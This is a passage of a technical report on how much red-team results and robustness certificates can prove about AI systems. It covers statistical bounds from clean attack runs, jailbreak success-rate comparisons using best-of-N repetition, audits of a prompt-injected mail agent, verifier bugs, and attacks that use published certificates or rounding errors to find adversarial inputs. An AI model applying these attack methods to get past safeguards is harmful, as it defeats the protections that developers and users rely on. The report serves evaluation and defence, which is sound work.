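Say the certifier's program writes 1,000 hostile messages independently of one another, and none of them makes the agent leak. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

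$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 1,000 attempts, the bound is about 0.3%. If the true success rate were any higher, the certifier would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing a clean result. The "rule of three", a shortcut used in medicine, approximates the bound as $3/n$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications.

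If each attempt has a 0.3% chance of success, an attacker succeeds at least once in 100 attempts about 26% of the time, and at least once in 1,000 attempts 95% of the time. The 95% figure follows from the definition of the bound. However many attempts the certifier makes, a clean result can't rule out a 95% chance that an attacker who makes the same number will succeed at least once.

Both percentages are worst cases, because they put the true rate exactly at its upper bound. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that upper bounds chosen out of caution can backfire in later calculations. They recommend starting from a probability distribution that reflects existing knowledge and updating it. If the certifier starts by treating all success rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the clean result leaves the attacker with 100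 attempts about a 9% chance of success on average. Another standard starting point gives about 5%. Neither starting point accounts for the many similar defences that the certifier knows have failed.

### What counts as one attempt

The 0.3% bound requires 1,000 independent attempts. Suppose the certifier instead sent 100 messages to each of ten mailboxes. If a quarter of all mailboxes leaked every time and the rest never did, there would be about a 6% chance that none of ten randomly chosen mailboxes leaked. The clean result is therefore compatible with an average leak rate of about 25% per message.

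The certifier can avoid this problem by counting mailboxes. Ten clean mailboxes give an upper bound of 26% on the share that leak to an attacker with 100 messages, even if the messages to one mailbox aren't independent. The example claim from the start of this report allowed leaks from at most 5% of mailboxes under such an attack. To support it at the 95% level, the certifier needs 59 clean mailboxes, each attacked with 100 messages.

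Messages can also be similar because the program built them from the same template. The standard correction divides the number of attempts by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of attempts per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example with 25 attempts per template and a correlation of 0.1, which leaves 29% of the original number. The certifier's 1,000 attempts would then count as roughly 290 independent ones.

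Developers don't always report what they counted. Kaur points to Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, where 4 of 328 test prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. The card gives only the number of prompts, so a reader can't work out the share of harmful responses, which is what a user would experience.

Success rates also differ between forbidden requests, which changes how much repeated attempts help. Suppose a jailbreak works 1% of the time on average. If each attempt has a 1% chance on every request, 100 attempts per request will succeed on about 63% of requests. If the jailbreak always works on 1% of requests and never on the others, 100 attempts per request will still succeed on only 1%.

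Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate where an attack lies between these extremes. (They are a different team from the one that developed PROSAC.) They make $n$ attempts on each request and fit a distribution to the success rates. They then predict the share of requests that $N$ attempts would break:

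$$\mathrm{ASR}_N\approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The fitted number $\alpha$ is small when many requests are nearly impossible to break. If 100 attempts break 60% of requests and $\alpha$ is 0.4, 1,000 attempts should break about 84%. The abstract reports an average error of 1.66 percentage points (the introduction gives 1.25) when predicting from 100 attempts to 1,000, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The ranking of attacks can also reverse as the number of attempts grows. One attack on GPT-4.1-mini was less successful than another on the first attempt but more successful by the fifteenth.

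This method doesn't help with a clean result. When there are no successes to fit, the best-fitting distribution predicts that no attack will succeed at any budget. The method also assumes that each attempt on a request has the same chance of success, which isn't true for an attacker who learns from the replies, as the one in Deep and colleagues' experiments did.

### Which attacks the bound covers

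The 0.3% bound applies to further messages from the same program, used in the same way. A different attacker may have a very different success rate.

The rounding classifier from the earlier example shows how much success rates can differ between attacks. If the certifier runs the standard gradient attack on it 1,000 times from the original input, all 1,000 runs fail. The resulting upper bound on that attack's success rate is correct, since the true rate is zero. But random changes to the input succeed about 1% of the time, and an attacker who accounts for the rounding succeeds every time. More runs of the gradient attack would lower the bound without making the classifier any harder to defeat.

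Kaur points out that a clean result on one distribution of inputs puts no upper limit on the failure rate under another, unless the certifier can link the two. Kaur also compared two public lists of harmful requests with 9,089 real chatbot queries. The listed requests were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. But most of those queries came from ordinary users, and a certifier needs a comparison with real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used for this.

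*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the chance that the next session will show a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. Statisticians first studied this problem by counting species. If a naturalist has seen many species only once, there are probably many more still unseen. The bound stays valid even if the developer checks it after every session and stops testing when it is low enough. The researchers tried it on records of real coding agents.

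This is useful for accidents. The method can correct for differences between the test inputs and those expected in use, but it still needs the distribution of inputs in use to be fixed. An attacker who finds one working message will change that distribution by sending it repeatedly, so an input that was extremely rare during testing can become common after release.

### How far a clean result should change the certifier's mind

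An upper bound doesn't tell the certifier how much more confident to be. Kaur calculates this by comparing an unsafe system, which fails at rate $p_u$, with an acceptable one, which fails at a lower rate $p_s$. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the probability of seeing it from the unsafe system divided by the probability of seeing it from the acceptable one:

$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n.$$

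The certifier multiplies its odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio. A ratio of 1 is no evidence, and a smaller ratio is stronger evidence of safety.

AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If an unsafe model fails on 0.1% of such prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05%, a clean run is 0.77 times as likely with the unsafe model as with the acceptable one. Someone who thought the model was equally likely to be either would lower the probability that it is unsafe from 50% to about 44%. The run also gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, but both models' rates are well below that, so the bound can't distinguish them.

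Solving for $n$ gives the number of clean attempts needed to push the ratio down to a chosen value $\tau$:

$$n\ge\frac{\ln\tau}{\ln\left[(1-p_u)/(1-p_s)\right]}.$$

The table gives Kaur's results when the acceptable system fails half as often as the unsafe one.

| Reduction in the odds that the system is unsafe | Unsafe system fails 1% of the time | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
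| By a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| By a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Testing for a failure that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many attempts. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest factor by which one result can change the odds within a given budget. If nobody can run more than 100,000 attempts, a clean result can't halve the odds of failures rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. A larger list of prompts doesn't help at that point, and Kaur argues that the developer should then rely on other kinds of evidence. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger is that rare, because nobody has measured the rates well enough.

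Kaur also objects to dismissing benchmarks altogether. If failures occur 1% of the time, 520 clean prompts are substantial evidence because they cut the odds by more than a factor of ten. That is fair for a fixed population of requests. But the comparison assumes that both systems fail at random, each at some rate, so a single failure in 520 prompts raises the odds by only a factor of 1.54 when the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%. A certifier should react far more strongly to one reproducible leak, since an attacker can send the same message again.

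### Attacks that separate safe from unsafe systems

A skilled attack can provide much more evidence per attempt than a list of prompts. Let $q_1$ be the probability that a whole campaign of attacks succeeds against an unsafe system, and $q_0$ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A clean campaign then provides

$$\kappa=\left|\log_2\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right|$$

bits of evidence, where one bit halves the odds that the system is unsafe.

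If an attack has a 90% chance of breaking an unsafe system and a 10% chance of breaking an acceptable one, one clean campaign provides 3.17 bits of evidence, which cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. Matching that with a fixed list of prompts would take about 4,400 clean results if the unsafe system fails on 0.1% of prompts and the acceptable one on 0.05%. If the attack has a 90% chance of breaking either system, a clean campaign provides no evidence. If the chances are 90% and 85%, even five clean campaigns provide only 2.92 bits. An attack known for breaking every system may therefore be a poor test if it also breaks systems the certifier would consider acceptable.

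An attack can count as successful against a product that meets its claim if the claim allows some leaks, or if the scoring program wrongly counts harmless replies as leaks.

Earlier, this report suggested starting with a one in five chance that an ordinary defence keeps its near-zero attack success rate against a capable adaptive attacker. That puts the odds at 4 to 1 against the defence. With Kaur's rates of 0.9 and 0.1, clean campaigns would change them as follows:

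| Clean campaigns | Odds against the defence | Probability that it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 4 to 9 | 69% |
| 2 | 4 to 81 | 95% |
| 3 | 4 to 729 | 99.5% |

Kaur also gives a rule for when to stop. A certifier who considers a wrongful pass 100 times as bad as a wrongful refusal should pass the product only once the odds that the pass is wrongful are 1 to 100 or lower. In this example, that would take three clean campaigns.

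The table is probably too optimistic, since it assumes the campaigns are independent. A tester who sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one campaign, not 100 trials. A second campaign has to start again with different people or a different program and no shared notes. Even then, two teams that have read the same papers may miss the same attack, in which case the second clean result adds little.

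### Estimating the two rates

Kaur's figures of 0.9 and 0.1 are illustrations, so a certifier has to estimate its own. To estimate $q_1$, it needs a positive control, which is a system with a known weakness. Zimmermann and colleagues' planted-example test provides one for a single attack on an image classifier. For human testers, the certifier can use the agents with hidden weaknesses described in the previous section, where Birch's team found nine out of ten and Ash's team found three.

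To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose an acceptable agent never leaks and the scoring is perfect, so $q_0$ is zero. If we take each team's detection rate at face value, a clean result from Birch cuts the odds that the agent is unacceptable by a factor of 10, and one from Ash cuts them by a factor of only 1.4. But ten agents are a small sample. A team that finds 61% of weaknesses in the long run will find at least nine out of ten about 5% of the time. A cautious certifier would use 61% for Birch, which lowers the factor from 10 to about 2.5.

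Birch's success rate against natural weaknesses could be even lower. Kaur adds that a model may behave better when it recognises a test, so a rate measured on the control system would overstate the team's chances against the real system. A list of defences the team has broken cannot replace a measured rate, because nobody knows how many weak defences the team tried and failed to break.

The other rate, $q_0$, is harder to estimate because nobody has a working mail agent that is known to be safe. The certifier can at least measure scoring errors by running the attacks on an agent with an empty mailbox, where every recorded leak must be a mistake. If the certifier can't estimate $q_0$, it can use the highest plausible value, which gives the lowest plausible amount of evidence.

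Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and the failure rates are assumptions. The formulas are correct for independent trials and easy to check. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the rates a certifier puts into them, and most test reports don't provide those rates.

### Testing by betting

The stopping rule in the previous section fixed the certifier's effort in advance, but testers often prefer to look at each result before deciding what to try next and whether to continue. Doing this invalidates ordinary significance tests. A tester who checks the usual p-value after every case, and stops as soon as it looks significant, is certain to eventually and wrongly conclude that a good system fails.

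Zhou and colleagues solve this problem with two competing hypotheses. The model's hypothesis is that the system performs well enough on every group of inputs above a certain size. The auditor's hypothesis is that the auditor's strategy will settle on a failing group within $m$ tests. The system fails the audit if the data refute the model's hypothesis and passes if they refute the auditor's.

Both tests work like a series of bets. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes the method as betting against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Large winnings are then evidence that the hypothesis is false.

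Suppose a developer claims that its system answers at least 85% of questions correctly in every group. The auditor starts with one dollar and bets that the accuracy in some group is only 65%. Each wrong answer multiplies the money by $0.35/0.15\approx 2.33$, and each right answer by $0.65/0.85\approx 0.76$. If the true accuracy is 85%, the average multiplier is

$$0.15\times\frac{0.35}{0.15}+0.85\times\frac{0.65}{0.85}=1,$$

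so the auditor can't expect to gain. Four wrong answers and one right one turn the dollar into about $22.70. If the claim is true, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, however the auditor chooses the questions and whenever the auditor stops. The auditor can therefore declare a failure after only five questions, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

A system takes longer to pass than to fail. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better than chance at refuting the auditor's hypothesis before the budget $m$ runs out, because an auditor who has found nothing so far might still find a failing group on the next try. From then on, the bet is reversed, and right answers earn money. If $m$ is 40 and the new bet is on 95% accuracy, the system has to answer 27 questions in a row correctly, starting with the fortieth, to reach $20.

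But a system can also pass because the auditor was weak. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, two strategies with sampling plans fixed in advance often passed systems that had a failing group. These results were mathematically correct, since the systems had passed those particular audits. An auditor who knew where the weakness was could expose it after 15 to 25 questions.

As explained earlier, passing guarantees robustness only if the budget grows without limit and the strategy is certain to eventually find a failing group whenever one exists. Failures are common in Zhou and colleagues' setting, so many strategies meet the second condition, including random sampling combined with a good enough statistical model of where the errors are. In the experiments, a failing group had to make up at least 5% of all inputs.

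The word "adaptive" can mislead a certifier. Zhou and colleagues use it to mean choosing test cases based on earlier results, whereas an adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence. The three-message trick that defeated the mail agent's filter might appear in fewer than one in a billion ordinary conversations. That is far below the 5% limit, so the trick wouldn't count against the model's hypothesis.

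A certifier can't solve the problem by lowering the limit or by drawing test cases from a collection of attacks. A much lower limit makes the search harder, and a collection covers only the kinds of attack that somebody has already thought of. Zhou and colleagues say something similar about auditors who write their own test cases, as most attackers of language models do. A pass then applies to the population of inputs that those test cases represent, which may differ from the inputs the product will receive in use.

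### PROSAC and the settings of one attack

PROSAC addresses a different loophole, which is that a developer can make any attack look weak by giving it too few steps or a bad step size. PROSAC tests a list of attack settings and passes the model only if its risk under attack stays below the permitted level for every setting.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the attack, the limit on changes to the input, and a finite list of settings.
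2. Draw a random sample of inputs that the developer didn't use in training.
3. For each setting, count how many inputs the model gets right before the attack and wrong after it, and calculate a p-value for the hypothesis that the true risk is above the permitted level $\alpha$.
4. Take the largest p-value, and declare the model safe only if it is at most $\zeta$.

Using the largest p-value protects against choosing a convenient setting. If any setting exceeds the permitted risk, its p-value is small enough to pass with probability at most $\zeta$. The largest p-value is at least as large, so it passes no more often.

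Feng and colleagues used 1,000 photographs, a permitted risk of 10% and a $\zeta$ of 5%. With their formula, a model passes if the most damaging setting defeats it on at most about 80 photographs. The threshold is below 100, or 10% of the sample, to allow for chance. The procedure limits only the risk of passing an unsafe model, so it may refuse many safe ones.

Trying every setting takes a lot of computing, so the team uses a search program to look for the largest p-value. The program might miss the maximum, so they compensate with a stricter pass mark. But they give the size of this adjustment only up to an unspecified constant, so a certifier couldn't calculate the exact pass mark from the paper. Using a shorter list and running every setting on it would be safer.

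The guarantee does not cover other attacks, other kinds of change or larger changes. It also does not cover inputs that an attacker has selected, because the sample has to be random. For any one input, it is therefore much weaker than a mathematical certificate, which randomised smoothing, for example, can provide.

A defence that masks gradients could pass PROSAC easily. For example, a gradient attack that starts at the original input would fail against the rounding classifier at every setting, so all the p-values would be tiny and the classifier would count as safe under that attack.

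A certifier can make better use of the procedure by applying it to its own adaptive attack. It would design the attack on one set of images, fix the list of settings, and then run the test on a fresh set. A pass would support a precise statement about an attack that takes the defence into account.

### Comparing attack success rates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparisons of attack success rates often don't support the conclusions people draw from them. This matters to buyers, who will want to use these rates to decide which of two products is more robust. The paper requires that the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing, and that each rate be a valid measurement of its quantity.

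One published study reported that a new jailbreak succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. The researchers generated 392 answers to each request with the new method and scored the most promising one, but generated only one answer with the old method. A request with a 1% chance of success per answer has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 answers, so the new method would probably have looked better even if it were no better.

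Chouldechova and colleagues also tried repetition without any jailbreak. They sent each plain harmful request to a small Llama 2 model 50 times, with a setting that makes the answers more random, and at least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. Another study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on the same requests and model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but much of the apparent success of clever attacks may come from repeated attempts.

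Some researchers instead count an attack as successful on a request only if every attempt succeeds. *The Great Pretender* (2026) does this to measure how reliable an attack is. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts give a success rate of 97% when one success is enough and 3% when all five must succeed. Both figures are called "attack success rate". For the mail agent, one success should be enough, because a single leak causes harm.

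Errors by the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded, can also create a difference where none exists. If the true success rate is $a$, the expected measured rate is

$$(\text{share of successes recognised})\times a+(\text{share of failures wrongly flagged})\times(1-a).$$

In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, attacks succeed half the time on both of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. On one system, the judge recognises 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures. On the other, it recognises 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures. The measured success rates are therefore 60% and 46%. Such differences in error rates have occurred in practice. Two judges in an earlier study often mistook a safe type of answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

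Judge errors weaken clean results too. If the mail agent's scoring program detects only half of all leaks, zero recorded leaks in 1,000 attempts gives an upper bound on the leak rate of 0.6% instead of 0.3%. If it detects one leak in ten, the bound is 3%.

Test requests can fail to represent the behavior they are meant to test. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten requests that one study had used to represent prohibited political activity. One request clearly called for an answer that would break the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless. A model that answers all ten looks unsafe by this measure, though a model that refuses them all may only be unhelpful.

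Even when two tests match in every other respect, sample size limits what a comparison can show. By Kaur's calculation, a tester needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that one model fails on 1% of prompts and the other on 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is about 23%. The certifier might run the same 1,000 attacks on the mail agent and a competitor's agent, and record no leaks from the first and three from the second. If the two agents were equally robust and three attacks succeeded in total, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all three succeeded against the competitor's agent.

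## Mathematical robustness certificates

A mathematical certificate is a proof that no attack using a stated set of allowed changes can succeed on a particular input. Testing can't establish this, however many attacks fail, because a better one might have succeeded.

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model labels correctly and for which the developer has a proof that no allowed change to the input will alter the label. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas accuracy under attack is an upper bound. Suppose a program proves that a classifier's correct labels on 600 of 1,000 photographs will stay the same under every allowed change, and the best attack produces wrong labels on 300 of the others. The true robust accuracy is then between 60% and 70%, because neither the proofs nor the attacks have settled the remaining 100 photographs.

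A verifier is a program that looks for such proofs. Mangal and colleagues call a verifier sound if it never certifies an input that has a harmful change within the limit. A verifier is complete if it finds the harmful change whenever there is no proof. A sound and complete verifier would eventually settle all 100 photographs, but the problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the network's size.

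### Interval bounds

The two-input classifier from earlier computes the score $3a-2b+0.5$ and answers "yes" when it is positive. At $(1,1)$ the score is 1.5. If an attacker can move each input by up to $\varepsilon$, then $a$ is at least $1-\varepsilon$ and $b$ is at most $1+\varepsilon$, so the score is at least

$$3(1-\varepsilon)-2(1+\varepsilon)+0.5=1.5-5\varepsilon.$$

This is positive whenever $\varepsilon$ is below 0.3, so no attack within that limit can succeed. The attack described earlier succeeded with moves of 0.35, so the breaking point lies between 0.3 and 0.35. For this simple classifier, it is exactly 0.3.

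Interval bounds also work on the rounding classifier, which defeated the gradient attack. Rounding to the nearest 0.05 can shift each input by a further 0.025, so the score can fall by at most $5(\varepsilon+0.025)$. This proves robustness for $\varepsilon$ below 0.275, and attacks succeed just above that value, which makes the classifier slightly less robust than it was without rounding. A sound verifier would therefore find no proof at the limit of 0.35.

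In a network with many layers, the verifier computes the range of every value in the first layer, uses those ranges to bound the second, and so on up to the final scores. The ranges soon become too wide because the method doesn't account for how values depend on one another. Suppose $a$ and $b$ can each change by at most $\varepsilon$, one layer computes $u=a+b$ and $v=a-b$, and the next computes the score $u-v$. The score equals $2b$, so it can fall by at most $2\varepsilon$. The interval method gives a bound of $4\varepsilon$ because it combines the lowest $u$ with the highest $v$, which would require $a$ to be low and high at once.

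One remedy is to split the range of $a$ in half and bound each half separately, which lowers the figure to $3\varepsilon$. Further splits bring it closer to $2\varepsilon$, but a large network can need an enormous number of them. Another remedy is to pass a formula in $a$ and $b$ from layer to layer, instead of just a range, so that the $a$ terms cancel. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best programs combine the two remedies.

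Mangal and colleagues prefer a faster calculation, which divides the winning label's lead over the next label by the maximum rate at which moving the input can shrink that lead. For the two-input classifier, this gives $1.5/5=0.3$. The developer calculates the rate once for the whole network, so certifying a new input takes almost no extra time. But the rate for a deep network is usually the product of the rates for its layers, so a small overestimate in each layer becomes a large one overall.

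### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a proof without tracing anything through the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published its best-known form in 2019. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that it suits almost any network, since it changes only what happens before the first layer and after the last. For each image, the system does the following:

1. Make many copies and add random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$.
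2. Have the network label each copy.
3. Answer with the most common label.
4. From the counts, calculate a cautiously low estimate $p_1$ of the winning label's probability and a cautiously high estimate $p_2$ of the runner-up's.
5. Calculate the radius within which the answer can't change:

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 1.28 for a probability of 0.9 and $-1.28$ for 0.1. With noise of 0.5 and those two probabilities, the radius is $0.25\times 2.56\approx 0.64$.

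The formula works because changing the image only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If an attacker moves the image by a distance $d$, the winning label's probability can fall from 0.9 to no lower than $\Phi(1.28-d/\sigma)$. When $\sigma$ is 0.5, this bound stays above one half, and the label keeps its majority, as long as $d$ is less than 0.64.

The system can only estimate the true probabilities from the labels it gives a finite number of noisy copies. A confidence level of 99.9% means that, on any one image, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of giving too large a radius because of unlucky noise. On 10,000 images, about ten certificates could be false for this reason. The confidence level is not the rate at which attacks fail. A developer can get larger radii by using more copies. If every copy gets the same label and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, 1,000 copies support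 a radius of about 1.23 and 100,000 copies a radius of about 1.91.

A radius of 0.64 is an $\ell_2$ distance for the whole image. On a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, an attacker who spreads the change evenly can move each value by about 3 of the 256 brightness levels. On a standard large photograph with 150,528 values, the same radius allows less than half a level each. A developer who proves this radius for such a photograph therefore proves very little about an attacker who can change every pixel by 8 levels.

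The certificate also applies only to the majority vote. If the company ships the network without the vote to save computing time, the product has no certificate. The vote takes a lot of computation, and Mangal and colleagues report that researchers typically tested such methods on 1% of a standard set of large photographs.

### What verifiers can prove now

Ladner and colleagues give results for six image classifiers that a developer had trained to be easy to certify. For each classifier, a leading verifier ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images. The last column below adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy, which gives an upper bound on robust accuracy if the verifier decided every other image correctly.

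| Images and largest change per pixel | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
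| TinyImageNet, 1 level | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 level | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

In the first two rows, the standard network has the higher certified accuracy and the wide network has the higher upper bound, so a buyer can't tell from these figures which is more robust.

Certification still reduces accuracy a lot. At a limit of 8 levels, the best certified accuracy in the table is 35.49%. The adversarially trained classifier that Athalye and colleagues failed to break in 2018 kept 47% accuracy on the same kind of image with practically the same limit. The two figures come from different networks, so they aren't lower and upper bounds on the same quantity. A better attack could still lower the 47% figure, while the 35.49% figure can fall only if the proofs are faulty.

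The largest network in the 2026 competition is VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its 18 tasks range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. Difficulty depends on more than size, since another network has up to 67 million parameters but takes only two numbers as input. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify. Those in the image-classification benchmark have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and their developers had to cut layers and simplify the design to make verification feasible. That benchmark allows changes of one brightness level.

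### Certified wrong answers

A certificate guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, so it isn't much use if the answer is wrong. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that assigns the same label, with probability 0.75, to every image. Randomised smoothing would certify all of its answers, but if there were ten equally common categories, 90% of them would be wrong. The developer could truthfully report that it had certified 100% of the test images, so a certifier should always ask for certified accuracy, which in this example would be 10%.

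An attacked input can have a certificate too. Suppose an attacker moves the two-input classifier's input from $(1,1)$ to $(0.5,1.5)$. The score is now $-1$, so the classifier wrongly answers "no". Dividing the score's magnitude, 1, by 5 gives a valid certificate that no further move of less than 0.2 will change the wrong answer.

Mangal and colleagues prove that an input which passes a certification check when it arrives is not an adversarial example, provided the attacker moved it by no more than the certified distance. The original input then lies inside the certified region and has the same label. This doesn't contradict the example, because the attacker there moved each number by 0.5, well beyond the certified 0.2. Cullen and colleagues accept the guarantee for attackers who stay within the limit, but point out that in a deployed system the certificate alone doesn't show whether the attacker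 did.

They conclude that the only reliable and useful signal is a missing certificate. Even this signal seems less reliable and useful than they suggest, because the verifier may have run out of time or used loose bounds. Mangal and colleagues also warn that attackers can exploit failed checks to make a system less useful. For example, someone could flood a website with images that its classifier can't certify, leaving staff to review them all by hand.

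### False proofs

Proofs about networks usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the two-input classifier, a proof that covers moves of up to 0.29999999 has a worst-case score of only 0.00000005. Rounding errors in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can be larger than that, so the program being sold might answer "no" where the proof guarantees "yes".

Jia and Rinard used rounding errors to find adversarial examples for networks that a verifier had certified as robust, and Jin and colleagues attacked certified classifiers in a similar way. Zombori and colleagues designed networks that made a verifier produce false proofs, which a dishonest developer could also do.

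Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. At the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen programs gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a required counterexample (an input that shows the claim is false). A new, unfinished program had 955 such answers. The program in fourth place had 94, and the winner had one and solved 3,164 tasks. Some of these answers may be faulty counterexamples, so the counts don't give a rate of false proofs.

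A program with no recorded errors may still have produced false proofs, because the competition's organisers usually don't know the right answer beforehand. They overrule a claimed proof only when another program produces a valid counterexample, so if every program misses the same harmful change, a false proof counts as correct. Vibecheck, which came second, had no recorded errors, but its developers built it in two months, mostly with an AI coding assistant. A certifier would want more evidence than one competition before relying on it.

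Two of the competition's benchmarks address this. One includes networks with planted counterexamples that are hard to find with standard attacks, and the other turns logic puzzles with known answers into networks. Both are similar to Zimmermann and colleagues' planted examples, but they test the verifier instead of the attack. A certifier could run both before accepting a developer's proofs.

Rounding also creates a problem for the judges, because an input may break the claim on one computer but not on another. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that lay slightly outside the stated limits, so one program could be marked correct for proving a claim and another for "disproving" it. In 2026, the organisers required each counterexample to satisfy the input limits exactly and checked it with a fixed version of the software. If a counterexample's resulting scores missed the requirement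 by no more than 0.0001, the program that submitted it got its points, but the organisers didn't count it against a program that had claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the closest cases still depend on the reference software.

### Certificates as a guide for attackers

An attacker can use a published certificate to narrow the search for a successful attack. In the two-input example, an attacker who knows that the classifier is safe up to 0.3 can skip all smaller changes and try 0.31. Lowering $a$ and raising $b$ by that amount gives a score of $-0.05$, so the attack succeeds in one step.

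*Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a general two-stage attack. In the first stage, each step is just long enough to leave the regions that the certificates rule out. Once the attack has found a wrong answer, the second stage uses that answer's certificate to move back towards the original image. In the example, an attacker at $(0.5,1.5)$ knows that "no" holds for moves of less than 0.2, so it can return almost to $(0.7,1.3)$ in one jump, which makes the final change much smaller.

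The team reports that this attack produced the smallest changes 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%. But on large photographs, projected gradient descent succeeded on noticeably more images, though with larger changes.

These attacks all succeed outside the certified regions, so they don't make any certificate false. But an attacker who isn't bound by the limit can use the certificates to find a less visible change. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend keeping certificates, and the probabilities behind them, highly confidential. Secrecy helps against an attacker who can only send images, but one who has the network's weights can calculate the certificates. A certifier should publish the certified accuracy for the whole test set and withhold the radius for each input.

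### Checking a developer's proof

Suppose a developer hands over a certified accuracy of 66% and a folder of verifier output. The certifier should confirm the following:

1. The proof covers the network on sale, including any resizing, compression or voting around it.
2. The norm, the limit and the scale of the pixel values match the claim.
3. The test images are a random sample that the developer didn't use in training.
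4. The accuracy figure counts only correct labels and treats timeouts as failures.
5. The verifier gives the same results when the certifier reruns it, and a second verifier built by other people finds no counterexample.
6. The proved margin is larger than the rounding error on the customer's hardware.
7. For randomised smoothing, the product uses the same noise level as the test, and the report gives the number of copies and the confidence level.

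A certified accuracy is still measured on one sample. For 10,000 random images, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence, so the 66.04% in the table would support a claim of at least 64.8% certified accuracy for the population the images came from.

Rerunning a verifier can take days of computing. It would be better for the verifier to write out each proof in a form that a much simpler program can check, since checking a proof is easier than finding one. Researchers have begun to build such verifiers, but Ladner and colleagues describe requiring these proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition, so a certifier can't yet expect them from every developer.

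Attacks remain useful even when the proofs are good. A certifier can attack the certified images within the proved limit, where a single success would expose a false proof. Attacks on the uncertified images show how many are vulnerable and how many the verifier merely failed to settle. Verifiers also rely on attacks, and the winner of the 2026 competition settled 37% of its solved tasks by finding a counterexample. Rotations, stickers and other changes outside the proved limit need separate attacks or proofs.

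### Does certification end the cycle of defence and attack?

Mangal and colleagues argue that it does, for attackers who stay within the limit. Certified accuracy doesn't depend on which attacks exist, so no new attack within the limit can push the model's accuracy below it. Their proof requires that the correct label stays the same within the limit, as mentioned earlier, and that inputs with different correct labels are at least twice the limit apart.

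They also argue that accuracy, robustness and easy certification need not conflict, contrary to common belief. If inputs with different labels are far enough apart, some function always has all three properties. They acknowledge that training isn't guaranteed to find such a function. The 2026 results suggest that training mostly doesn't find one yet, since the networks certified against changes of 8 levels misclassify more than 40% of unaltered images.

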